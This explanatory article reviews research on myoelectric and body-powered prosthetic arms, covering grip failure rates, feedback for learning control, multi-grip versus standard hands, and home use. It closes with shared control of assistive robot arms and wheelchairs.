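A hand that works 98.5% of the time sounds reliable, but people grasp things very often. If each grip fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ grips is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{N}$$

and the average number of failures is $Np$. At 200 grips a day, an error rate of 1.5% gives three failures a day on average and a 95% chance of at least one. Even a ten-grip task, such as putting away a few dishes, goes wrong about one time in seven.

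The rates in the table below are estimates by Wolf Schweitzer, who lost his right arm below the elbow and argues strongly for body-powered devices. In *Academically published myoelectric arm control error rates since ~1980 remain extremely high* (2019), a post on his website swisswuff.ch, he collected error rates from research papers and fitted a trend line, which rose slightly from about 1.4% in 1980 to 1.7% in 2018. Tests closer to real use, with changes of arm position, gave error rates of 11% to 35%. He assumed 200 to 800 grips a day, and the table uses 200.

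| Error rate per grip | What it represents in Schweitzer's account | Average failures at 200 grips a day | Chance of at least one in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Lowest rate in realistic myoelectric tests | 22 a day | Nearly 100% |
| 1.5% | Typical published myoelectric rate | 3 a day | 95% |
| 0.01% | Highest rate he would accept | 1 in 50 days | 2% |
| 0.002% | Upper estimate for his body-powered arm | 1 in 250 days | 0.4% |

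The figures for the two kinds of arm are not directly comparable. The body-powered figure counts only broken cables and worn parts, which Schweitzer says need repair every 6 to 12 months on his own arm. It leaves out every grip that slipped or missed while the arm was working properly. It also comes from an arm he had spent years improving. When he used commercial parts, the cable tore every 4 to 10 days, which he converts to an error rate of 0.03% to 0.12%.

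Schweitzer also tested both kinds of hand on the same task, lifting a power drill by bending the elbow. A motorised multi-finger hand let go in roughly 40% of lifts, while his body-powered hand did not fail in about 100 lifts. This is a fairer comparison, but the tester was one man with a strong preference, using a body-powered arm he had adapted to himself and wore every day.

The published myoelectric error rates are also a poor guide to how often users drop objects, because many of them measure how often software misclassifies a recorded muscle signal. In *Translating Research on Myoelectric Control into Clinics* (2017), Vujaklija, Roche and colleagues compared classification accuracy with practical tests in seven amputees who used a pattern-recognition hand. Two of them scored just below 40 out of 100 on a standard hand-function test, but one had an accuracy below 70% and the other above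 85%. In a test of moving blocks over a barrier, a person with 89% accuracy on the relevant hand movements moved 5 blocks, while another with 79% moved 12.

Accuracy measured in the laboratory can also overstate how well a prosthesis works in practice. When the team measured accuracy the way laboratories usually do, with the prosthesis off and the arm in one position, it averaged over 90%. Yet most participants could not finish the practical tests until the software had been retrained with the prosthesis on.

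The formula also wrongly assumes that failures are independent. In practice, they cluster in certain people and also in certain positions, as with the person who could not close the hand with the arm pointing down. A wearer whose hand fails only when reaching down can learn to use the other hand for low shelves. A wearer whose hand fails just as often, but at random, cannot predict the failures or plan around them.

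### How people learn what a hand will do

An internal model is the nervous system's learned prediction of what the arm, or a device attached to it, will do in response to a command. It works without deliberate thought, unlike a mental model, which consists of explicit beliefs, such as beliefs about when an AI system makes mistakes. People depend on internal models because information from the senses arrives late, which makes it impractical to steer fast movements by continuous correction (Engels, Shehata and colleagues, *When Less Is More*, 2019). Someone picking up a cup therefore chooses a grip force before touching it, then uses the result to adjust the next attempt.

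A prosthesis user has to build a new model of how the device responds, and the controller determines what feedback is available to learn from. Suppose a man intends to close the hand but also slightly tenses the muscles that control the thumb. With a regression controller, the thumb drifts a little as the hand closes, so he can see the error and tense differently next time. With a classifier, the hand closes and he sees no sign of the stray signal until it is strong enough to make the thumb move instead of the fingers. That error seems sudden to him, although the signal had been building up for some time.

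In *Audible Feedback Improves Internal Model Strength and Performance of Myoelectric Prosthesis Control* (2018), Shehata, Scheme and Sensinger tested whether suppressing the smaller signals weakens the internal model. To measure how much people learned from their mistakes, they fitted a straight line to the errors in successive attempts:

$$\text{error}_{n+1}-\text{error}_{n}=b_1\times\text{error}_{n}+b_0$$

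Here $\text{error}_n$ is the angle between the command the person should have given on attempt $n$ and the one they gave. The left side is the change in error from one attempt to the next. The constant $b_0$ is any change that happens regardless of the last error, and $-b_1$ is the adaptation rate. If $b_0$ is zero and someone is off by 20 degrees, an adaptation rate of 1 brings the next error to zero, a rate of 0.5 leaves 10 degrees, and a rate of 1.2 overshoots by 4 degrees. The researchers measured error only at the start of each attempt, before people could react to what they saw, so it reflects the planned command.

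They also measured the smallest disturbance people could notice. On one of two attempts, the software rotated the controls by some angle, and the person had to say which attempt it was. Large rotations are easy to detect, since a 90-degree rotation swaps one movement for another. The researchers combined this threshold with the adaptation rate and the noise in the person's signals to estimate internal model uncertainty, where a lower value means a more confident, or stronger, model.

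Twenty-four people with intact arms used muscle signals to move a cursor on a screen. With regression control, the average adaptation rate was 0.98 and the threshold for noticing a rotation was about 45 degrees. With classifier-like control, the rate was 0.46 and the threshold was 59 degrees.

An earlier study by the same group had found better immediate performance with the classifier, as expected, since it filters out stray signals. In this study, accuracy on simple targets was 73% with the classifier and 65% with regression, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.36). This study therefore gives stronger evidence that hiding partial signals weakens the user's internal model than that it helps at the start.

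### Letting users hear the hidden signals

To keep the classifier's steadier movements without hiding the information, the researchers then let the classifier decide what moved but played sounds that carried the signals it had suppressed. In the cursor study, this raised the adaptation rate from 0.46 to 0.86. Shehata, Engels and colleagues (2018) tested the same idea with a real robotic hand in *Improving internal model strength and performance of prosthetic hands using augmented feedback*.

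Fourteen people with intact arms wore the prosthetic hand on a splint, with eight electrodes around the forearm. Each of four movements had its own tone: 400 and 500 hertz for closing and opening the hand, and 800 and 900 for the two thumb movements. Each tone grew louder as the muscle signal for its movement got stronger. Someone trying only to close the hand would therefore hear a second tone if their muscles also produced a thumb signal, even though the thumb stayed still.

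The test object was a plastic block, nicknamed the virtual egg, that lit up as "broken" if the grip exceeded about 3 newtons. Participants had under ten seconds to bring the thumb into place, close the fingers and carry the block over a barrier. Seven people did all the tests without sound and then again with it.

| Measure | Without sound | With sound |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transfers | 37% | 65% |
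| Time per successful transfer | 8.4 s | 8.3 s |
| Adaptation rate | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Smallest rotation noticed | 58.5° | 44.6° |
| Internal model uncertainty | 1.8 | 0.22 |

The sound always came in the second round of tests, so practice could have contributed to the improvement. The other seven participants therefore took all the tests twice without sound. Neither their transfers nor their internal model measures changed significantly, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Seven people are too few to rule out a small practice effect, but in the 2019 paper, Engels and colleagues checked more directly by comparing the two groups' second rounds. They again found more successful transfers and lower uncertainty with sound.

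However, the benefit may come from people correcting their grip during each lift rather than from the internal model. People who heard the tones adjusted their grip more often, which suggests that they were using the sound in this way. That would raise the number of unbroken eggs even if they had learned nothing lasting. Shehata and colleagues did not test what people retained once the sound was removed. In the earlier cursor study, some people went on to use the classifier without sound and were more accurate on simple targets than before. But that comparison involved only a handful of participants, who had also had more practice.

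Engels and colleagues found further reason to doubt that a stronger internal model was responsible. They added two more groups of seven. One felt a short buzz on the arm each time the hand touched, lifted, put down or released the block, and the other got both the buzz and the tones. All three kinds of added feedback improved transfers compared with vision alone, to 65% with sound, 55% with the buzz and 70% with both, but these three figures did not differ significantly.

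Only sound on its own lowered internal model uncertainty, to 0.22, compared with 2.14 for vision alone. When the buzz was added to the sound, uncertainty was 2.0. Yet the group with both kinds of feedback did no worse than the group with sound alone, as it should have if good grasping required a strong internal model. Either people can grasp well without a strong model of the controller, or the tests miss part of what people learn. Engels and colleagues suspect the tests miss something, because people who felt the buzz developed steady, routine grips, which are normally a sign of good prediction.

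### What the adaptation rate actually measures

The adaptation rate has a mathematical flaw that affects these findings. Suppose someone learns nothing, and every error is an independent random draw with variance $\sigma^2$. The fitted slope is then

$$b_1=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{error}_{n+1}-\text{error}_{n},\ \text{error}_{n})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{error}_{n})}=\frac{0-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}=-1$$

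The adaptation rate is 1, which is supposed to indicate perfect correction. This happens because a large random error is usually followed by a smaller one, and the formula counts the decrease as a correction by the person.

Members of the same research group examined the problem in *Conventional analysis of trial-by-trial adaptation is biased* (Blustein, Shehata and colleagues, 2018). In simulations with extreme noise, the calculated adaptation rate approached 1. When the team asked 12 people to hit a target 70 times with a computer mouse, all 12 had a higher rate late in the session than early on. The rate depends on which attempts the researcher analyses, so Blustein and colleagues recommend using only those made after learning has levelled off.

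This weakens both the claim that sound made people adapt better and the uncertainty figure, which uses the adaptation rate. The improvement was already doubtful by the researchers' own standard, since a rate of 0.75 corrects a quarter too little and 1.2 corrects a fifth too much. The smallest rotation people noticed did improve with sound, and it does not depend on the flawed formula. But the tones also gave people extra information about their own signals during that test, so they may have heard the change instead of predicting it. The rise in transfers from 37% to 65% is unaffected because it is a simple count.

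### When extra feedback helps

Earley, Johnson and colleagues tested what happens when a device's behaviour suddenly changes. For *Joint speed feedback improves myoelectric prosthesis adaptation after perturbed reaches* (2021), 16 people with intact arms steered a two-part arm on a screen, using their elbow angle to control the upper part and muscle signals to control the lower part. In some sessions, the researchers added a tone that rose in pitch as the lower part moved faster, because people judge joint speed poorly by eye.

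In steady use the tone did not reduce errors. When the experimenters suddenly doubled the sensitivity to muscle signals, people who could hear the tone made smaller errors over the next few attempts, though they did not adapt measurably faster. A wearer whose socket has just shifted might also benefit, but Earley and colleagues did not test prosthesis users. Their participants also moved the muscle-controlled joint too little and compensated by moving the elbow too far. Control of the muscle-controlled joint was several times noisier, so they may have been relying more on the joint they could predict.

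All of these feedback experiments used people with intact arms in short laboratory sessions, and in the robotic-hand studies the electrodes stayed in place throughout. They did not reproduce the moving sockets that caused much of the unwanted movement in Chadwell and colleagues' tests. Better feedback can help a wearer learn how the controller interprets muscle signals, but it cannot make a false signal from a loose electrode predictable. Some participants found continuous tones distracting, so brief signals when the hand touches or releases something may be easier to tolerate. According to *A Review of Sensory Feedback in Upper-Limb Prostheses*, such signals have reduced slips in experiments, and commercial devices now provide them.

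A simple hand also gives some feedback without added equipment. *Examining the physical and psychological effects of combining multimodal feedback* compared hands that always close in the same way with hands whose speed follows the strength of the muscle signal. Users of the simpler control could identify objects by listening to the finger motors, because a motor that always runs the same way stops sooner on a large object than on a small one. Added feedback did not help them identify objects better. Without added feedback, users of the variable-speed hand did poorly, since they could no longer judge how far the fingers had closed from the length of the motor's sound.

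## When more functions help and when they do not

Unexpected movement is one reason to prefer a simpler device. Another is that extra functions may not be worth the effort of using them. A standard myoelectric hand has a single grip, in which the thumb closes against the first two fingers. A multi-grip hand, such as the i-Limb (introduced in 2007), has five jointed fingers and 14 to 36 grips, depending on the model. These include a fine pinch, a key grip and a pointing finger for pressing buttons. Multi-grip hands also cost more and need more repairs.

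### Multi-grip and standard hands compared

Kerver, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *The multi-grip and standard myoelectric hand prosthesis compared*, tested 14 experienced Dutch users of multi-grip hands twice, once with their own prosthesis and once with a standard one, in random order. Both kinds of hand used the same two muscle electrodes, so the researchers could lend a standard hand to anyone who needed one. They asked everyone to wear the standard hand at home for a week before testing them with it. Eleven of the 14 had used a standard hand before, for an average of 17 years.

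| Test | Multi-grip hand | Standard hand |
|---|---|---|
| Moving three clothespins up to a vertical rod | 23.8 s | 16.3 s |
| Moving them back down | 22.4 s | 17.7 s |
| Moving a cylinder and a tray between shelves | 15.6 s | 14.5 s |
| Hand-function test, score out of 100 | 44.1 | 51.9 |
| Blocks moved over a barrier in a minute | 17.4 | 15.1 |

Only the first difference passed the 1% threshold, which the researchers set because they ran many tests. They chose the sample size for a 5% threshold, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. But four of the five results lean towards the standard hand, so a large undetected advantage for the multi-grip hand is unlikely.

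The tests were not ideal for showing what extra grips can do. Moving clothespins takes force, which multi-grip hands lack, and requires no change of grip. The shelf test was meant to reward changing grips, but participants seldom did. In the 26-task hand-function test, one person never changed grip, six changed it on one to five tasks, another six on six to ten tasks, and only one on more than ten. A multi-grip hand left in one grip is, in effect, a standard hand that squeezes less firmly.

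Researchers had also hoped that a choice of grips would reduce the load on the rest of the body. People with a prosthesis often lift the elbow or lean the trunk to angle the hand correctly, which may strain the joints over the years. Motion sensors showed that ten of 13 participants moved the shoulder the same way with either prosthetic hand. The other three moved it differently with each, one of them probably because the researchers had set the clothespin rods at the wrong height.

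For the rest of the study, the 14 multi-grip users and 19 people who used a standard hand filled in the same questionnaires, with ratings from 0 to 10 where higher is worse. On average, the multi-grip users rated their hands worse for noise (6.0 against 3.1), vulnerability to damage (6.1 against 2.7) and difficulty in putting on clothes (5.0 against 2.1). They also gave worse ratings for grip force and the physical effort of control, but were much happier about holding or shaking hands (1.9 against 6.6). Overall satisfaction hardly differed between the groups.

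Different people rated each type of hand, so the hands may not explain all of the differences in ratings. The standard-hand users had owned their current prosthesis for 29 years on average, and the multi-grip users for three. Anyone who disliked a standard hand had probably stopped using it long before the study. Familiarity may also affect performance. Engdahl and colleagues tested people who each had two types of arm. The man who had owned both types for 23 years showed less difference in movement between them than the others did.

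A larger survey's results are consistent with the Dutch study. *Prosthesis usability experience is associated with extent of upper limb prosthesis adoption* combined hours of wear, days of wear and everyday tasks into a single adoption score. People with single-function myoelectric devices had the highest average score, followed by people with body-powered, cosmetic and multi-function myoelectric devices. After adjustment for amputation level and other differences, the 45 multi-function users still had lower adoption scores than the body-powered users. Lower adoption was therefore associated more with the added functions than with the motor. The survey covered only current users at one point in time, and people with harder problems may get the more complex hands.

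### Why people leave the extra grips alone

Interviews with users suggest why the extra grips add so little. For *Users' and therapists' perceptions of myoelectric multi-function upper limb prostheses*, Franzke, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2019) interviewed 15 users and seven therapists in the Netherlands and Austria. Nearly all described switching between functions as a major problem under direct control. They found the special muscle contractions it requires slow, unreliable and mentally tiring, and one man could not produce the co-contraction at all. Most users kept to two or three functions because they could not remember the triggers for more.

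Many users preferred to twist the shoulder or trunk to position the hand, or to use the other hand. One called this taking "the path of least resistance". Two people liked an i-Limb feature that changes the grip when the wearer moves the hand in a set direction, although they still found it slow. A third found it useless because he had to stand still for it to work.

Some users also avoided using their prosthetic hands for fear of breaking them. One avoided difficult tasks because a repair could cost 2,000 euros, a new glove 300, and either might leave him without the prosthesis for two or three weeks. Six users did not find their hand fragile, and five of them had the Michelangelo, a multi-function hand in which not every finger has a motor. Kerver and colleagues had left that model out of their comparison.

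Even so, people do not necessarily regret having the choice. Seven of the 15 users were satisfied with direct control, and some found that jointed fingers close better around a mug or a key card. In the Dutch comparison, users chose the multi-grip hand for its look and out of interest in new technology, as well as for the extra grips. Such reasons can lead someone to keep using a multi-grip hand even if it scores no better in a test.

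### A trial in which people preferred the more complex control

If switching is the problem, extra functions should be worth having when users no longer need to switch between them. *Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Outperforms Direct Control for Transhumeral Amputees* (Hargrove, Miller and colleagues, 2017) tested this in eight men with amputations above the elbow. All had undergone a nerve-transfer operation, in which surgeons connect the nerves that once served the lost hand to remaining muscles in the upper arm. When one of these men tries to close his missing hand, part of his upper arm contracts and gives a signal for "close".

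Each man received a prosthetic arm with a motorised elbow, wrist and hook or hand, and used it at home for six to eight weeks with direct control and for a similar period with pattern recognition. The researchers randomised the order, with four men starting on each scheme. The hardware was the same in both periods.

| Result after the home period | Pattern recognition | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
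| Time to move three clothespins | 90 s | 137 s |
| Blocks moved over a barrier | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| Skill rating by an observer | 47.3 | 44.4 |
| Men who preferred it | 7 | 1 |

The difference in clothespin times was statistically significant, as was pattern recognition's advantage on the hand-function test that Kerver and colleagues used. Scores on that test rose over the home period with pattern recognition and stayed flat with direct control, so the men were apparently still learning to use pattern recognition. The other two differences could be due to chance. Moving blocks needs only the elbow and the hook, and the operation gave these men enough separate signals to move both at once with direct control. Pattern recognition therefore showed a benefit only where the task would otherwise have required switching.

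All but one of the men preferred pattern recognition, because they no longer had to switch or to concentrate on tensing one muscle without the other. The men noticed unintended movements under both schemes. They also had to recalibrate the software an average of 33 times during the home period. The man who preferred direct control had done worse with pattern recognition on every test.

However, the men's preference for pattern recognition did not lead them to wear the arm more. The average man wore it for 148 hours with pattern recognition and 139 with direct control, a difference that chance could explain, and five of the eight men wore it longer with direct control. One of those five wore it for 41 hours with direct control and 15 with pattern recognition, but still said he preferred pattern recognition. The men said they left the arm off because of its weight, the battery, heat and a sore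 shoulder, and none mentioned poor control.

The trial has other limits. The men knew which scheme they were using, and two of the researchers had a financial interest in a company that sells pattern recognition systems, though the trial used none of its products. All eight were experienced myoelectric users who had had a nerve transfer and had three joints to replace, so they had more to gain than someone who has lost only a hand.

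The four users with pattern recognition experience in Franzke and colleagues' interviews had amputations below the elbow and had not had this operation, and they were less favourable. After 10 to 50 hours of practice on an experimental system, they agreed that it was faster and felt more natural when it worked. One used the fine pinch much more often because it no longer required a switch. But the system failed more often than their earlier control scheme, which was tiring but fairly dependable, and all four found it too unreliable for daily life, especially in heat or damp or when a heavy load pulled on the socket. One of them carried bags of potatoes at work and quickly lost control of the hand.

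### The DEKA Arm at home

The DEKA Arm has six powered grips and a powered wrist, and versions for higher amputations add an elbow and a shoulder. Wearers control it mainly with motion sensors on top of their feet. The home study examined whether people still wanted such a complex device after using it for up to 12 weeks.

Of the 18 people who completed the home period, 16 already used a prosthesis, and 14 of those preferred the DEKA Arm's overall function to that of their own device. Fourteen could do something with it that they could not do with their own, while seven found the opposite. Only two preferred its weight and three its look, and opinion on its controls split nine to seven. These people gained functions they valued and accepted a heavier arm.

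When laboratory training ended, 16 of the 18 people who finished the study wanted to receive a DEKA Arm. After the home period, 12 still did, four were unsure and two did not. In so small a group, a change of that size could be due to chance. Dropout is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. According to *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm*, 57% of those who started the study did not finish, and two-thirds of those who withdrew gave at least one reason connected with the arm. The 12 who still wanted one were 29% of the original 42. The true share probably lies between that figure and the 67% among people who finished, because some left for unrelated reasons.

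### What people do with a prosthesis at home

Laboratory tests mostly measure grasping. To see what people do at home, Spiers, Cochran and colleagues sent head-mounted cameras to eight people with one missing arm or hand and asked them to film themselves doing household chores (*Quantifying prosthetic and intact limb use in upper limb amputees*, 2021). Analysts labelled more than 27,000 actions by either hand in almost 16 hours of the footage.

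Among people with amputations below the elbow, 79% of actions with a body-powered device did not involve gripping. They pushed things, steadied them, hung bags from the hook or clamped objects against the body. The share of actions without gripping was 60% for myoelectric devices and between 16% and 19% for the intact hand. The project's final report, *Studying Upper-Limb Amputee Prosthesis Use to Inform Device Design* (Dollar, Spiers and colleagues, 2018), gives the number of actions per minute. These figures are medians for this group.

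| Device | Grips per minute | Other actions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Body-powered | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Myoelectric, one function | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Multi-function | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Users of body-powered devices gripped somewhat less often than the others, but they differed mainly in pushing and steadying things far more. Their high share of non-gripping actions therefore does not mean that they used the device little. People with multi-function hands gripped almost the same number of times as people with single-function hands, but hung objects from the hand about half as often, which Dollar and colleagues suggest may come from worry about damage.

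The medians are rough because there were so few participants, some of whom supplied footage with several devices. But the finding about non-gripping use fits older research. Dollar and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which 66 amputees did three activities at home and used the prosthesis largely for supporting, pushing and clamping. More grips don't help with those tasks, and a fragile finger or an expensive glove makes them riskier. Franzke and colleagues' users also said that the intact hand did the moving and the prosthesis did the holding.

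A prosthesis that only holds things can still be valuable. Grips with the prosthesis lasted about seven seconds longer on average than grips with the intact hand. People would carry something from room to room in the prosthesis for minutes, which left the intact hand free.

### A user who designs his own arm

Wolf Schweitzer, who collected the myoelectric error rates for his website, is a forensic pathologist who examines bodies at death scenes. *Case-study of a user-driven prosthetic arm design* (Schweitzer, Thali and Egger, 2018) compares an i-Limb with a body-powered arm that he has developed for his own use since 2008. He had used prostheses at work for five years, and for the comparison he wore each system intensively on the job for two weeks.

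The job is harder on a device than any kitchen work. In his 48 most recent cases, the examinations lasted from half an hour to six hours, at temperatures from −14.5 to 30.3 degrees, and the bodies weighed 50 to 130 kilograms. Sweat broke the i-Limb's electrode contact after ten minutes, and the hand often dropped things that he carried for more than eight metres. Its protective glove could tear within ten minutes of light work.

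As a designer, he dealt with the body-powered arm's weaknesses himself. He rebuilt the cable mount that kept wearing out, moulded a shoulder anchor to fit his body, put a soft liner in the socket and added a steel wrist with a quick lock. The lock lets him switch between a hook for typing, a voluntary-closing gripper for turning a body, and a hand for meetings. Changing tools takes a moment, but it gives him extra grips and keeps each tool simple.

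Schweitzer and colleagues put the hardware cost at 198 dollars per working hour for the i-Limb and about 5 for the body-powered arm. They spread the price of the 80,000-dollar i-Limb hand over 2,520 hours of work, which comes to about 32 dollars an hour. The rest is for gloves, which cost several hundred dollars each and which they assumed would be replaced every three hours. Someone in an office would wear out far fewer gloves.

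They conclude from this that research should turn to body-powered arms, because the faults of myoelectric ones seem impossible to remove. One man's experience can't support so general a claim, but it does show that heavy, sweaty work can make a multi-grip hand nearly useless, and that patient tailoring can make a simple device much better than the catalogue version. Even he found that typing and meetings went at least as well without a prosthesis.

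### A daily value calculation

A rough sum shows how these costs and benefits combine. Suppose a person uses a device $N$ times a day. Each use saves $g$ seconds compared with managing without it, fails with probability $p$ at a cost of $c$ seconds, and takes $a$ seconds' worth of attention. Wearing the device at all costs $m$ seconds a day for putting it on, charging, cleaning and repairs. Its daily value is then

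$$V = N(g - pc - a) - m$$

The formula and numbers below are illustrative and do not come from a study. The complex device saves more time per use, but it fails more often and needs more attention and upkeep.

| | Complex device | Simple device |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day, $N$ | 100 | 100 |
| Gain per use, $g$ | 5 s | 3 s |
| Probability of failure, $p$ | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Cost of a failure, $c$ | 60 s | 60 s |
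| Attention per use, $a$ | 2 s | 0.5 s |
| Fixed daily cost, $m$ | 300 s | 60 s |
| **Daily value, $V$** | **−180 s** | **+184 s** |

Each use of the complex device saves $5 - 1.8 - 2 = 1.2$ seconds, so 100 uses a day save 120 seconds, but upkeep takes 300, a net loss of 180 seconds. Each use of the simple device saves 2.44 seconds, so 100 uses save 244 seconds, or 184 after 60 seconds of upkeep. At the rate of gripping in the home videos, 100 grips would take a little over an hour of chores, so 100 uses a day is plausible.

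Improving one thing at a time rarely rescues the complex device.

| Change to the complex device | Its daily value | Beats the simple device (+184 s)? |
|---|---|---|
| It never fails | 0 s | No |
| It needs no attention | +20 s | No |
| Upkeep falls to 60 s | +60 s | No |
| Failures and attention fall to the simple device's level | +144 s | No |
| Attention and upkeep fall to that level | +210 s | Yes |
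| Failures and upkeep fall to that level | +234 s | Yes |
| Each use saves 9 s instead of 5 | +220 s | Yes |

Using the complex device more does not help, because each use is worth less than a use of the simple one. If its failures and attention demands matched those of the simple device, each use would be worth 4.44 seconds, and it would be the better choice above 120 uses a day. A heavy user and an occasional user could then sensibly choose different devices.

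A larger gain per use is the only single change that reverses the result. The men in the nerve-transfer trial were roughly in that position. With an elbow, wrist and hand to replace, they had more to gain from extra functions than someone who only needs a hand to steady a jar. Pattern recognition also saved them attention. In the formula, cutting attention by 1.5 seconds per use offsets up to 2.5 additional failures in every 100 uses when a failure takes a minute. If a failure is equivalent to losing ten minutes, because something breaks or someone is hurt, the same saving offsets only one additional failure in 400 uses. That may be why a man who lifts sacks of potatoes and a man who folds laundry disagree about the same controller.

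The example favors the simple device because its failure rate is a thirtieth of the complex one's. The failure rates of the two myoelectric hands in Kerver and colleagues' study were much closer. In 364 attempts at the hand-function tasks with each hand, people failed 19 times with the multi-grip hand (5.2%) and 13 times with the standard one (3.6%). If the simple device in the example also failed 3% of the time, its value would fall from 184 seconds to 10, still more than the complex one's but hardly enough to make it worth wearing.

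The formula also separates the decision to wear a device from the decision to use one of its functions, which surveys tend to merge. The decision to wear it depends on all the terms, including upkeep. Once the device is on, the upkeep is already done, and the wearer should use a function whenever its gain exceeds the expected harm from failure plus the attention it takes. For a second grip, the gain is only the improvement over the first grip, and the attention includes switching to it and back. A person can therefore be right to wear a multi-grip hand every day and never change its grip.

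Seconds are a poor measure of some things that matter to people, such as pain or embarrassment. On the original numbers, someone who valued the look of a five-fingered hand at a little over six minutes a day would be right to choose the complex device. The formula also treats all uses as alike, but a person who owns both devices can keep the complex one for the days when its extra functions matter most. That may be part of why the veterans so often used myoelectric arms as spares.

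## Sharing control with the machine

By the daily value formula, a complex device becomes more worthwhile if it takes less attention. One way to save attention is to let the machine do part of the work. Under shared control, the user and the machine both determine the movement, so the user gives fewer commands but also decides less. Researchers have tried this with robot arms, feeding robots, wheelchairs and prosthetic hands.

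Robot arms for people with paralysis show why users might want the help. Placing a gripper takes six settings, three for its position and three for its angle. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) explain in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* that someone with a one-dimensional control, such as a switch worked by sipping and puffing on a tube, can change only one setting at a time and has to switch modes to reach the others. Prosthesis users who tense both muscles to switch control from the hand to the wrist have the same problem on a smaller scale.

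### Inferring what the user wants

Shared control starts with a signal from the user, such as a push on a joystick, a glance or a muscle twitch. Software combines this signal with data from its cameras and other sensors to infer what the user is trying to do. The controller merges the user's command with its own to move the arm. The user watches the result and corrects it with a new signal, and the cycle repeats.

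Software can easily infer the wrong intention. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the difficulties for people who steer a robot with their eyes. People look at many things they don't want, so software that treats every look as a choice will select objects by accident. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king whose touch turned everything to gold. People may also want something they aren't looking at. In an interview study that the review cites, one person described looking at the interviewer while thinking about the bottle behind.

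The machine also has to detect when the user needs help. Nejati Javaremi and Argall asked 20 people, eight of them with spinal cord injuries, to do household tasks with a robot arm, and looked for signs that they were struggling. Among the injured participants, tasks felt harder when the arm moved less smoothly (a correlation of −0.47) and when they gave commands more often (0.42). Frequent mode switching correlated more strongly with difficulty in uninjured people (0.49) than in injured people (0.26). Software tuned on uninjured volunteers would therefore rely too heavily on mode switching when deciding whether to help injured users.

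When a system correctly infers what the user wants to do, it can help a great deal. In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, two people with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) moved a robot arm with signals recorded from their brains. The system used the arm's path to infer when the user wanted to pick something up, then blended in its own commands for a secure grasp. With this help, both people moved objects more successfully, and their movements were more accurate and less difficult.

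### What blending does when the machine is wrong

The simplest way to combine the two commands is a weighted average:

$$u = (1-a)\,u_{\text{user}} + a\,u_{\text{machine}}$$

Here $u$ is the movement the arm makes, and $a$ is the machine's share of control, between 0 and 1. At $a = 0$ the user has full manual control, and at $a = 1$ the machine ignores the user's command.

Suppose a woman wants a cup on her left and pushes the joystick to move the arm left at 10 centimetres a second. If the software infers that she wants the cup, it commands the same velocity, and the arm moves as she directed whatever the value of $a$. If it infers that she wants a bottle on her right, the arm's motion depends heavily on $a$.

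| Machine's share, $a$ | Movement if the machine is right | Movement if it is wrong | Speed she must command to cancel the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 cm/s left | 6 cm/s left | 15 cm/s left |
| 0.5 | 10 cm/s left | None | 30 cm/s left |
| 0.8 | 10 cm/s left | 6 cm/s right | 90 cm/s left |

The last column is the command needed to bring the arm back to 10 centimetres a second towards the cup. If her joystick can command at most 20 centimetres a second, she can fully correct the mistake when the machine's share of control is 0.2. At 0.5 she can only get the arm moving left at 5 centimetres a second, and at 0.8 it keeps moving right even at full joystick. A machine with a large share of control therefore seems to follow her commands perfectly until it makes a mistake, and then she can't stop it by steering.

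Most mistakes are less extreme, because the objects are seldom in opposite directions. If the cup and the bottle are 60 degrees apart and the user and the software each have half the control, the arm moves between them at 8.7 centimetres a second and reaches neither. Many systems also reduce the problem by adjusting $a$ during the movement, for instance by raising it only when the software is confident about the user's aim.

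How accurate the inference has to be depends on how well the person manages alone. Suppose she can move the arm towards her target at an average speed $s$ without help, the machine moves at speed $m$, and it infers the right target with probability $q$. If a wrong target lies in the opposite direction, the average speed towards the right one is

$$(1-a)\,s + a\,m\,(2q-1)$$

This is greater than $s$ only when

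$$q > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{s}{m}\right)$$

If the machine moves at 10 centimetres a second and she manages 6, it has to be right more than 80% of the time to help. If she manages only 2, the threshold falls to 60%. The threshold doesn't depend on $a$, so adjusting the blend can't make a less accurate machine helpful. The calculation counts only speed and assumes that the machine never revises its inference, but it gives one reason why a person with little movement may welcome help that someone with more movement finds a nuisance.

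Some systems add a correction to the user's command instead of averaging. *AssistMe* (Teodorescu and Carlson, 2022) describes a wheelchair controller that works this way. If the driver asks for 0.5 metres a second towards a wall and the software adds −0.3, the chair aims for 0.2. The software is meant to help only as needed, so that the driver keeps control when no obstacle is near. The controller outperformed a simpler rule-based one, but only healthy participants tested it, so the experiment can't confirm the paper's claim that wheelchair users want to keep as much control as possible. An earlier study of wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries, cited by Nejati Javaremi and Argall, did find this preference.

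### Less effort without more satisfaction

The clearest comparison of manual and automatic control among people with paralysis comes from a three-week trial in Florida. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues recruited ten people who had lived with spinal cord injuries in the neck for an average of almost 17 years. Without help from the robot or another person, most couldn't pick up any of the six household objects in the test.

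The researchers randomly assigned each person to control a robot arm in either manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, the person steered the gripper's position and angle. In automatic mode, the person clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm reached for it and grasped it. In weekly sessions of one to two hours, everyone fetched objects from a shelf at counter height and another close to the floor.

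*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) compared people who controlled a gripper manually with people who used an automatic mode. Automatic mode required much less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied. The two groups took about the same time. Manual users were slower with objects on the low shelf, where the gripper blocked their view, while shelf height made no significant difference to automatic users.

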